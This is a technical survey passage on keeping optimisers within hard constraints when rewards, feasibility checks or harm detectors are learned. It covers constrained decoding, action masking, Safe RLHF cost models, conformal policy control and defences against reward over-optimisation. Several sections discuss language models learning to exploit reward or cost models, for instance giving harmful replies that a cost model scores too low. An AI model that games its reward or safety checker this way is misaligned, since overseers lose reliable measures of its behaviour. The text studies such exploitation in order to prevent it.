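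Correct conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two feasible outputs, which *AdapTrack* (2025) takes as the formal goal of constrained decoding. In the example, correct conditioning makes every feasible output 9.2 times as likely as before, while masking makes those that start with A 100 times as likely and leaves those that start with B unchanged. If a single later token decides whether A's continuation is feasible, masking moves the distribution by 0.9 × log 100 = 4.1 nats, compared with 2.2 for correct conditioning. By the identity above, no distribution over feasible outputs can be closer to the generator than the correct one. Masking produces mostly feasible outputs that start with A, and a proxy trained on the generator's outputs has few such examples in its training data.

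Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they prompted the model for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without a constraint. When they masked its output with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, it complied only 30% of the time, because once it had started with 0, it could only finish 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that even for a model that rates all 17 valid strings equally, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

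In these examples, the mask excludes every token that cannot lead to a valid output, so a more precise parser would not help. The exact probability of the next token w is proportional to

P(w | text so far) × c(text so far + w),

where c is the probability that the unconstrained model would complete the text feasibly. Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces every c above zero with 1. For a simple generator, such as one that draws amino acids uniformly, a dynamic programme can calculate c by counting feasible completions. In a language model, each token's probability depends on all the preceding text, so the calculation does not break up into small parts.

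### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), learns c from its own samples. It starts by setting c to 1 for every permitted prefix, as the mask does. After each sample, it works back from the last token to the first and subtracts the probability of the continuations that the parser ruled out. In the example with A and B, one sample that starts with A could reduce the estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample would start with B about 92% of the time.

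ASAp's estimates converge to the true values, but often slowly. Park and colleagues used Mistral-7B to draw 2,000 samples with ASAp and 2,000 with masking on each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, masking produced 363 correct outputs and ASAp 69, because masking's bias happened to favour the most likely outcome. In some cases, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. On the SQLite grammar, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

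Their own correction starts with one masked output and revises it repeatedly. At each step, it keeps part of the current output x, regenerates the rest with masking to obtain y, and accepts y with probability

min{1, [P(y) × q(x | y)] / [P(x) × q(y | x)]},

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and the unknown feasible fraction cancels out of it. If each proposal in the A and B example is a completely new output, the method always accepts a move from A to B, but it accepts a move from B to A only 1% of the time. The share of B rises from 10% to 66% after ten steps and approaches 92% with more, so a better distribution costs many generations per output.

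On the same kinds of problems that Park and colleagues used, ten steps with completely new proposals reduced the estimated KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. The team also used 100 generated scripts as starting points for an automated search for bugs in SQLite. In an hour, the search reached 28.3% of the program's branches with masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best variant of the new method. That variant was not the closest to the correct distribution, so fidelity alone does not explain the gain. The experiments used one language model and two programs.

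### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Lipkin and colleagues address both the distortion and the time it takes to check an entire vocabulary. Their algorithm draws a token from the unmasked distribution and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, the algorithm removes it and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking, but in most steps the algorithm checks only two or three tokens. On a pattern-matching task, full masking took 6.9 seconds per output and this method took 0.13.

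To correct the distortion, the algorithm estimates the total probability z of all valid tokens at each step. After accepting a token, it continues drawing until it accepts another, and calculates

ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds and ψ is the total probability of those rejected in the first. On average, ẑ equals z. Sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops several partial outputs in parallel, multiplies each one's weight by ẑ, then tends to drop those with low weights and duplicate the others. An output that starts with A would lose 99% of its weight at the next token. However, with five parallel outputs, there is a 59% chance that none starts with B, and reweighting cannot restore an option that is missing from the pool.

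The table shows results on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B models. The correction used five parallel outputs, and the filter used ten complete samples. The figures are accuracy, except for molecules, where they are a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1. Seconds per example are in brackets.

| Task | No constraint | Local constraint | Ten samples, filtered | Local constraint with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
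| Database queries | 53.0% (0.8) | 56.9% (1.1) | 60.0% (2.8) | 60.8% (5.3) |
| JSON documents | 68.3% (2.4) | 78.1% (3.8) | 84.5% (6.2) | 90.3% (10.5) |
| Planning goals | 3.2% (1.1) | 18.0% (0.8) | 20.5% (4.6) | 52.8% (2.6) |
| Molecules | 0.150 (0.5) | 0.568 (0.6) | 0.539 (2.0) | 0.568 (1.5) |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% (0.1) | 99.3% (0.1) | 78.1% (0.3) | 99.0% (0.4) |

The correction helped most with planning goals, where the unconstrained model was almost never right. For database queries, filtering ten ordinary samples was about as accurate as the correction and took half the time. On the last two tasks, the correction added time without improving the result. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement to local checks that permit a token only if a valid completion exists, which prevents dead ends.

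None of these methods optimised a learned reward, so the results show how well they sample feasible outputs, not which of those outputs a proxy would score highest. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model with the mask in place, using a reward computed on complete outputs. In principle, a model trained this way can learn to start with B. If the reward is a learned proxy, the model can also learn to exploit it, and a KL limit on training is one way to restrain that.

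### Masks and penalties in reinforcement learning

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking with penalties for invalid actions in μRTS, a simple strategy game. An agent earned one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it to base. For every action, it had to select a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions were valid, so a position chosen at random had a 12.5% chance of being valid on the smallest map and a 0.35% chance on the largest.

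The team trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalties were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action. The table gives average points per game, with the best of the four penalties for each map.

| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
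| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the three larger maps, the other agents needed between 2,000 and 17,000 steps. Most penalised agents learned to avoid invalid selections but earned almost no reward. With a penalty of 1, agents scored zero even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from exploring.

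Agents that trained with a mask still depended on it afterwards because they never learned which actions were invalid. Without it, they selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game on the largest map, in games of at most 200 steps. If four actions have equal probability and one is invalid, the mask gives the other three a probability of one third each, and the training update leaves the network's score for the invalid action unchanged. Developers could instead use the mask to choose actions but calculate the update from the unmasked probabilities. In the experiment, this made the policy change much more abruptly between updates, and training on the largest map took nearly three times as long to reach 40 points.

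The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so agents could still choose invalid values for other parameters. The result shows that masking makes learning much faster when valid actions are rare, but the experiment did not test a mask that rules out every invalid action. The reward was the game's own score, so there was no proxy error to exploit.

### Representations in which every string is valid

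A designer can also build the constraint into how the generator encodes its outputs. To represent a tour of five cities, for instance, the generator can produce five numbers, and a decoder visits the cities in increasing order of their numbers. Any five different numbers give a valid tour, so no mask or filter is needed. Similarly, every string of symbols in SELFIES, a text notation for molecules, decodes to a molecule that respects the rules for how many bonds each atom can form. The molecule may still be impossible to synthesise, because the encoding enforces only the rules built into it.

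For the artificial protein problem, the generator could output indices instead of letters, with each index selecting from a list of the letters that may follow the previous one. Every string of indices then gives a feasible sequence, but random strings do not give uniformly random feasible sequences. When a letter has few permitted successors, all of its probability is divided among them, which is the same distortion that masking causes. Changing one index can also change which letter the next index selects, and so alter a long stretch of the sequence. An evolutionary search that makes small changes to the indices may therefore take large steps in the design space, away from the designs on which the proxy has data.

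### Constraints that need a complete output

To mask a token correctly, the checker must determine whether any feasible completion remains. This is easy for a spending limit, since a total that has passed the limit cannot come back down. Other constraints can be very hard to check. In a sparse road network, for example, deciding whether a partial tour can still visit every remaining city once and return is as difficult as finding such a tour.

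Designers can use a looser mask that removes only choices known to make a valid output impossible, then check the finished output. Suppose that 10% of outputs have the right format and 10% of those pass the final check. If a mask enforces the format without distortion, the feasible fraction rises from 1% to 10%, and the chance that a batch of 64 contains no feasible output falls from 53% to 0.1%. A loose mask still lets some failures through. In the JSON results above, the parser could detect only some violations before the document was complete, which probably explains much of the 22% failure rate under the local constraint. Lipkin and colleagues also describe a rule that no word may exceed five letters, under which a sentence that has reached "a 30-yr fixed mortg" is still valid but has almost no natural continuation.

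A mask that is too strict removes good outputs before the proxy can score them. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies mismatches between the programs a constraint permits and those the task requires. When the two match, constrained decoding helps small language models more than large ones.

Some constraints can be checked only once the output is complete, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a protein expresses in living cells. A mask cannot rule out any tokens during generation in these cases, so only rejection sampling remains. For proteins, each check is a laboratory experiment, so finding ten feasible candidates among 1,000 would mean trying to produce all 1,000. A model that predicts expression from the sequence would be a much cheaper filter, but its errors would affect which candidates reach the proxy.

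## When feasibility is predicted by a learned model

A rule can be absolute even when every practical test for it makes mistakes. An antibody that cells do not express is useless, but engineers cannot test every candidate, so they have to predict expression from past results. Chemists likewise have to predict whether a molecule can be synthesised. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Guo and Schwaller, 2025) adds the condition that the synthesis must use particular building blocks. Developers who forbid a language model from giving harmful replies have no exact test for harm, so they fit a model to human labels.

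When the feasibility checker is exact, the optimiser can exploit only the proxy's errors. With a learned checker, it can also exploit the checker's errors, because the search may find infeasible outputs that the checker accepts. The proxy then scores those outputs, and its scores may be arbitrary outside the feasible set F.

### Filtering when feasible candidates are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are feasible, and a classifier accepts 95% of the feasible ones and 2% of the infeasible ones. It accepts 95 of the 100 feasible candidates and 198 of the 9,900 infeasible ones. Only 95 of the 293 accepted candidates, about 32%, are feasible.

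The classifier is right about 98% of the candidates, but rejecting all of them would be right 99% of the time. For 95% of the accepted pool to be feasible, the classifier could accept only about one in 2,000 infeasible candidates. A second classifier with the same error rates would raise the feasible share to 96% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both made the same mistakes, the second would remove nothing from the accepted pool.

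These figures assume that nobody has searched for the classifier's errors. Selecting by proxy score can make the result much worse, because infeasible answers often break a limit in a way that improves the objective, as Jiang and colleagues found with routing problems. If the proxy scores of the 198 infeasible candidates average one standard deviation higher than those of the 95 feasible ones, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the highest-scoring candidate is feasible only about 2% of the time.

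If the classifier wrongly accepts one sequence, it will probably accept many close variants too, and a search that creates new candidates from accepted ones can fill its population with those variants.

### A cost model for harmful replies

Safe RLHF, the multiplier method that Pandit and colleagues used as their comparison, relies on a learned checker. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to label a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators also ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

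For a pair in which annotators judged reply a more harmful than reply b, the cost model's training loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) × C(a)) − log σ(s(b) × C(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model to rank replies. On its own it would not provide a threshold, because adding the same constant to every cost leaves the difference unchanged. The other two terms place the boundary between harmless and harmful replies at zero.

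Dai and colleagues first require every reply to have a cost C ≤ 0. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they instead limit the average cost, and they can tighten that limit with an adjustable margin.

Averaging has a particular drawback with this cost model because the loss treats σ(C) as the probability that a reply is harmful, which puts the cost C on a log-odds scale. Lowering one reply's cost from −4 to −8 reduces its predicted chance of harm by less than two percentage points. In the average, that four-point drop in cost offsets a rise from 0 to +4 for another reply, whose predicted chance of harm increases from 50% to 98%.

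The team trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round, they collected replies from the current model, had people label them, and retrained the reward and cost models before further reinforcement learning. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. This gives some protection against exploitation of the cost model, since a harmful reply that it wrongly accepts in one round can become a labelled example in the next. However, the procedure does not correct cost model errors that are first exploited in the last round.

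Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. Dai and colleagues also plotted rewards and costs for each round, but those scores came from learned models. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a related dataset of human preferences, likewise used a fixed cost model to show that predicted costs fell after Safe RLHF training. A fall in predicted cost could mean that the replies became less harmful, or that the model learned to give harmful replies that the cost model scores too low. Only a separate evaluation, such as the human one, can distinguish these explanations.

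Later methods mostly change how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, estimates the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. A guarantee about the cost model's score does not cover harm that the cost model fails to detect.

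### Weighting by the probability of feasibility

Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments one after another. A statistical model predicts the value of each untested design, along with its uncertainty, and the engineer updates the model after every result. For constrained problems, a standard method multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of feasibility:

a(x) = E[max(0, t(x) − t*)] × P(g₁(x) ≤ 0) × … × P(g_M(x) ≤ 0).

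Here t* is the best feasible value measured so far, and each g is a constraint. If the predictions are independent, the product equals the expected improvement when an infeasible result counts as no improvement. If the model predicts a constraint value with mean m and standard deviation s, and its errors are normally distributed, the probability of meeting that constraint is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When m is −1, this probability is 84% if s is 1 but only 58% if s is 5.

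With this formula, a large expected improvement can make up for a low probability of feasibility. A design with an expected improvement of 2 and a 90% chance of feasibility scores 1.8. Another with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance scores 3, so the engineer tests it, although it will probably fail. That is reasonable if a failure uses up just one experiment and the final design must pass the test. The formula is a poor way to choose an output that nobody will check, because a faulty proxy can inflate the expected improvement without limit, enough to outweigh even a correct prediction that the design is probably infeasible. To prevent this, the engineer can require a minimum probability of feasibility before comparing expected improvements.

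Small errors also accumulate when there are many constraints. If a design has an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 68 constraints, it has only about a 50% chance of meeting them all.

Om, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization*, replace the search for a single best design with sampling. Their method, CiBO, trains a generative model on the designs measured so far, several neural networks to predict the objective, and one network for each constraint. It then aims to sample from

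(generator's density at x) × exp(β × r(x)),

r(x) = mean prediction + γ × disagreement − λ × total predicted violation.

The disagreement is the standard deviation of the objective networks' predictions, so the method favours designs whose predicted objectives are uncertain. It ignores uncertainty in the constraint predictions, because the team considered that using several networks per constraint would take too much computation. If a constraint network wrongly predicts a small negative value, the design receives no penalty.

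High-scoring feasible designs may lie in many separate regions, which makes direct sampling difficult. The generator turns random noise z into a design x, and the corresponding distribution over z is smoother, so Om and colleagues train a second generative model to sample z. They convert the samples into designs, keep those with the highest r(x), and evaluate them with the true objective and constraints. They then add the results to the data and start the next round.

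These measurements reveal errors in both kinds of network. Om and colleagues report better results than several competing methods on three synthetic and four more realistic problems, with 60 to 200 variables and up to 68 constraints. They counted only designs that satisfied the true constraint functions. In a harder version of the synthetic problems, the constraint functions returned only yes or no. The team had to supply ten feasible designs at the start because finding the first one was too difficult for every baseline.

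### Treating the data as the feasible region

Some engineers have many feasible examples but no record of failures. Kong, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Constrained Samplers for Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, treat the region that the examples cover as the feasible set. Their method, DiffOPT, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. If D(x) is the density of the data and p(x) the proxy score, DiffOPT aims to sample designs with probability proportional to

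D(x) × exp(β × p(x)).

If D(x) is zero, the product is zero whatever the proxy predicts. As β increases, the samples concentrate on the highest-scoring designs where D is positive.

Sampling has two stages. In the first, the proxy's gradient steers the diffusion model as it removes noise. This brings the samples close to good designs, but their distribution is not exactly the intended one. The second stage makes small random moves that tend to increase log D(x) + β × p(x). An optional Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step rejects any move to a design with zero density.

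Kong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the first stage cannot leave the region that the data cover. The proof uses the exact gradients of the log-density, but in practice a neural network estimates them. A learned density may be very small but not zero outside F. Suppose an infeasible design has a millionth of the density of a good feasible one but a proxy score 5 points higher. Once β exceeds about 2.8, the infeasible design is the more likely sample.

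The method can also exclude good designs, since a region may lack examples only because nobody has tried it. But staying near the data limits exploitation of the proxy, which Kong and colleagues expect to be reliable only there. Increasing β weakens this protection by letting the proxy outweigh differences in density even where D is positive.

In a two-variable test where the feasible region was known exactly, the team trained the diffusion model on 6,000 points from an oval that contained two of a known function's three best points. The samples moved to those two points.

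A second test used learned proxies for three molecular properties. Each method generated 1,000 molecules, and the table shows how many were invalid (with the standard deviation over five runs) and the best total score among the valid ones.

| Method | Invalid molecules | Best total score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffOPT | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 1.641 |
| MINs | 38.2 ± 24.7 | 1.097 |
| CbAS | 46.8 ± 13.9 | 1.305 |
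| DDOM | 63.6 ± 3.6 | 1.521 |
| Gradient ascent on the proxy | 80.0 ± 19.2 | 1.487 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 880.0 ± 59.3 | 0.250 |

DiffOPT had the fewest invalid molecules, but its lead over MINs is small compared with the variation between runs. Its advantage in total score is clearer. Validity, probably checked with chemistry software, does not mean a chemist could make the molecule. Ease of synthesis was one of the three properties in the total score.

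In a further experiment, the team replaced the learned proxies with exact calculations of the properties and selected among diffusion samples without using gradients. This produced no invalid molecules, compared with 37.6 per 1,000 for an evolutionary search. Sampling from the diffusion model once and reweighting the samples by score also produced none, so the generator alone can account for the result.

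### Learning from failures

In *Learning from Invalid Data*, Giannone, Regenwetter and colleagues liken learning a boundary from valid designs alone to training a classifier with examples of only one class. Their method also uses designs known to break the constraints.

A generative model with distribution G should match the distribution V of valid designs. If N is the distribution of invalid designs, then

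log(G/V) = log(G/N) − log(V/N).

Introducing N changes nothing when the densities are exact, because it cancels. With limited data, the team has to estimate the two ratios on the right, so they train one classifier to distinguish generated designs from invalid ones and another to distinguish valid designs from invalid ones. If a classifier sees both classes equally often and gives a design probability f of belonging to the first, the estimated ratio is f/(1 − f). Training then penalises the generator for producing designs in invalid regions more often than the valid data warrant. The team got better results when they also compared generated and valid designs directly.

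Invalid designs far from the valid ones are easy to collect but do little to locate the boundary, because many different boundaries separate the two groups perfectly. Designs that only just fail are much more useful. An optimiser's rejected outputs may be a good source of these, particularly those that a learned checker accepted and a real test then rejected.

For proteins, this means recording failed expression attempts, which are useful for training a model of expression even though they cannot help train the binding proxy.

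On two-dimensional test problems with known invalid regions, the method produced up to 98% fewer invalid samples than the same kind of model trained only on valid data. It improved connectivity and stability fourfold in a block-stacking problem, and constraint satisfaction by 15% in a benchmark for designing load-bearing structures. Giannone and colleagues also found that using ten times as many valid examples made almost no difference to constraint satisfaction, while adding invalid examples that made up less than 10% of the data improved it tenfold. They trained generators to satisfy constraints, but did not test how these would behave under strong optimisation of a learned reward.

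### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

In robotics, collecting examples of failure may be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from expert behaviour that contains no violations. If an expert repeatedly passes up an easy way to earn more reward, some constraint probably rules it out. For example, a robot's detour around an apparently empty area is evidence of an obstacle there.

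The method, CF-KKT, learns from the demonstrations how actions change the system's state. It uses this model to generate behaviours close to the expert's that would earn more reward, and treats them as synthetic violations without anyone having to carry them out. It also fits the constraint to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. In the simplest case, these conditions require that if reward can still increase, the direction of steepest increase points straight into a constraint the expert has reached. If the expert could improve the reward while staying well inside every learned constraint, the learned constraints must be wrong.

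This reasoning depends on the expert being close to optimal and, in the main version of the method, on a known reward. If an expert stops at x = 1 because the true reward peaks there, but the learned reward keeps rising beyond that point, the method would infer a limit at x = 1 that does not exist. The mistaken limit might still help by keeping an optimiser away from designs that the reward model overrates, but it could also block good designs that the expert never considered.

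Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on simulated control tasks. They report that it recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, even though those methods also had access to behaviour that might violate the constraints.

### Conformal policy control

The methods described so far try to improve a model of feasibility. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far an optimised generator may depart from one already known to be safe enough. Conformal methods use checked examples, called calibration data, to set a threshold that controls the error rate on new examples.

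Let S be the safe generator and O the optimised one. The method samples outputs with probability proportional to

min(O(x), β × S(x)).

A very small β gives the safe generator, and a very large β gives the optimised one. The method sets β using outputs of the safe generator whose feasibility is already known.

Suppose there are three types of output, and that 1% of type A, 10% of type B and 80% of type C are infeasible. The safe generator rarely produces type C, but the optimiser has learned to favour it.

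| Generator | Type A | Type B | Type C | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 19% | 1% | 3.5% |
| β = 1 | 33% | 63% | 3% | 9.3% |
| β = 2 | 24% | 71% | 5% | 11.2% |
| β = 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Optimised, no limit | 10% | 30% | 60% | 51.1% |

The designer doesn't know the rates in the last column and has to estimate them by reweighting the calibration data. With β = 10, type C is 20 times as common as under the safe generator, so each calibration example of type C counts 20 times. Out of 1,000 calibration outputs, only about ten are of type C, yet they carry a fifth of the total weight. Optimisation therefore moves the generator towards outputs for which there are few calibration examples.

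To allow for this, the method adds an imaginary infeasible example with the largest weight any new output could have. That raises the estimated violation rate by about 0.3 percentage points at β = 1 and by 2 points at β = 10. The method tries increasing values of β and stops before the estimate exceeds the designer's tolerance, α. If α is 10% and the options are 1, 2 and 10, it would typically choose β = 1.

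For a loss between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when a different calibration example is left out. If the loss is 1 for an infeasible output and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a violation. With α = 10% and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

The theorem assumes that the safe generator's true violation rate is at most α, that the method can calculate each output's probability under every generator, and that the prompts or starting designs keep coming from the same distribution. When optimisation continues for several rounds, the calibration data come from a series of generators, each of which depends on earlier results. The proof covers only the exact weights, which account for this dependence but take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues therefore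 approximate them by treating the past generators as a single mixture, and estimate the largest weight from samples.

The guarantee applies to an average over calibration sets and new outputs, so it does not show that any particular output is feasible. The tolerance also cannot be zero, because the imaginary example always adds something to the estimate. Even if 1,000 calibration outputs are all feasible and have equal weight, the lowest tolerance the method can meet is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A designer whose constraint allows no violations still has to check each output.

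Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial protein problem with an exact feasibility check. They repeatedly trained a small language model to improve sequences of 32 letters. More than 80% of the model's outputs soon became infeasible without control, whereas the method kept the violation rate near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. Those tolerances are useful for exploration but far too high for final outputs.

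The team also compared the method with constrained Bayesian optimisation on a synthetic two-variable problem. The optimiser had no access to the feasibility constraint, so it used a learned classifier to predict feasibility. The Bayesian method had a violation rate above 40% in all three settings. Adding conformal control kept the rate below 40%, with similar or better rewards.

In both tests, the calibration data had correct feasibility labels. For proteins, getting such labels would require expression experiments. If the labels came from a learned checker instead, the bound would apply only to the checker's predictions. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the classifier labels all 293 accepted candidates as feasible, so their estimated violation rate would be zero even though 68% are infeasible.

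## Limiting exploitation among feasible outputs

Even with an exact constraint checker, the optimiser can choose a feasible output c that the proxy overrates and miss a better feasible output b. Most safeguards against this replace the proxy score p(x) with a more conservative estimate L(x), or keep the search near the training data.

If c has the highest cautious estimate in the feasible set F, then L(c) is at least L(b). If L also does not overrate c, the loss obeys

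t(b) − t(c) ≤ t(b) − L(b).

The designer can therefore lose no more than the amount by which L underestimates the value of the best output, b. The loss from this pessimism is small when b resembles the training data but may be large when it doesn't.

| Safeguard | Change to the constrained problem | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative training | A proxy trained to give unfamiliar outputs lower scores | Examples of outputs the proxy may overrate |
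| Ensemble | A cautious estimate from several proxies | Proxies that make different errors |
| KL or support limit | A restriction on the generator | A reference generator or a model of the data |
| Source critic | A restriction or penalty on each design | The original dataset |
| Cap | A target level for the proxy score | True evaluations to set the level |

### Conservative training

Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, add a term to the proxy's training loss:

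average squared error + w × (average prediction on searched designs − average prediction on data).

Training repeatedly searches for designs with high predictions under the current proxy, then lowers those predictions relative to the ones for the dataset. The weight w controls the strength of this extra term. In a constrained problem, the designer should repair or filter the designs found by the search before training lowers their predictions. Otherwise the term may mostly lower scores outside F, which the checker already makes irrelevant.

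Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, compared 16 methods on eight design tasks with learned proxies. When each method was limited to one design per task, conservative models had the second-best average rank. On a task that rewards water-repelling molecules, their designs averaged 30.8, while the best molecule in the dataset scored 11.3. On Branin, a two-variable test function, they scored −3,099, although the dataset contained a design scoring −13.

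### Ensembles and confidence bounds

A designer can also train several proxies from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation from their mean. One common variant subtracts a multiple of the variance instead, and another takes the lowest prediction. The table applies them to three invented feasible outputs.

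| Output | Four predictions | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 14 | 9 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 12, 13 | 12 | 11 | 11.75 |

Ranking by lowest prediction puts output 2 above output 1, while the variance rule ranks them the other way round. Both rules rank output 3 above the other two. If output 3's true value is 2, all four proxies make the same error, so comparing them does not reveal it. Using the lowest prediction is safe only if at least one proxy does not overrate the output.

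In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both variants with four reward models. As in the 2022 over-optimisation experiment, a larger "gold" reward model supplied the true objective. The proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The team then trained Alpaca-7B against the ensembles and reported that over-optimisation still occurred. Their explanation is that several models can consistently overrate the same unfamiliar replies.

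### KL and support limits

A KL limit keeps the trained generator close to a reference model, usually the initial one, whose outputs may differ from the reward model's training data. The limit may therefore exclude replies that the reward model scores accurately and allow some that it scores inaccurately.

Dai and colleagues instead model the reward model's training data directly. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses one network to predict both a reward for the whole reply and a probability for each next token. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold, 0.0001 in the main experiments. If the policy generates an unsupported token, training assigns the resulting text a value of −15, chosen to be lower than any value the text could otherwise have. The values of supported tokens stay the same.

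The team proves that an idealised version converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The proxy still makes errors inside the supported region. In one run, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported replies and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, so lack of support was a useful warning sign.

The test also checks each token separately, so a 200-token reply passes if every token has a probability of 0.001, even though the reply as a whole is extremely unlikely.

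The gold score continued to rise under BSPO with all three proxy sizes. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at larger KL distances than an ordinary KL penalty did. In a further test, the team trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives win rates against the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
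| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest prediction from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods. Here the ensemble did prevent the decline seen with PPO, though it gained less than BSPO. The replies did not have to meet any hard constraint.

### Source critics

For designs such as molecules, Yao and colleagues train a second network, the source critic, to give higher scores to designs from the dataset than to designs from the search. They limit how steeply its score can change, so that the difference between the two average scores measures how far apart the two groups are. If c(x) is the critic's score, the constrained problem becomes

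maximise p(x), subject to c(x) ≥ average of c over the dataset.

This is a demanding condition. If critic scores are spread symmetrically, about half of the original designs fail it. In practice, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ and maximises

p(x) + λ × [c(x) − average of c over the dataset],

so a high predicted value can compensate for a low critic score.

The method, adaptive source critic regularisation, chooses λ repeatedly during the search by trying 200 settings. For each setting, it samples random designs, finds the one where the combined score is closest to flat, and uses that design to approximate a bound on the best score attainable under the constraint. It then keeps the λ that gives the tightest bound. The critic also needs regular retraining because the search keeps producing new designs.

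With Bayesian optimisation as the underlying search, the method had an average rank of 3.8, the best of the 16 methods, when each submitted one design. The same search without a critic averaged 8.8. On six of the eight tasks, the method's single design was better on average than the best design in the dataset.

The molecule task shows the kind of error the critic can prevent. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the dataset had two or more carbon rings, and the proxy's typical error on those was 25.5, compared with 4.6 over the whole dataset. Rings lower the true score, but the search without a critic proposed a molecule with two. With a critic, it proposed one without rings that scored 22.1, about twice the best score in the dataset. Results on this task varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 33.2 across ten runs.

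### Caps at the turning point

A designer who can occasionally evaluate the true objective can look for the point where a higher proxy score stops improving it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) calls this the proxy point and trains the model to stay there.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The reward had two components, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR is a formula that compares the wording of a reply with that of a reference reply. The intent score comes from a learned classifier and is 1 if both replies have the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

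The experiment used an average of six other text metrics in place of the true objective, three measuring overlap with the reference and three measuring diversity. The team chose metrics that would eventually fall as either reward rose, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment could therefore test a remedy for over-optimisation, but could not show how common the problem is in practice.

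The procedure had two stages:

1. Train models on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and record both rewards and the evaluation score throughout. Fit a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards, then find its highest point in the region with enough data.
2. Train a new model to stay as close as possible to the initial one in KL divergence, while holding each average reward at the level found in the first stage.

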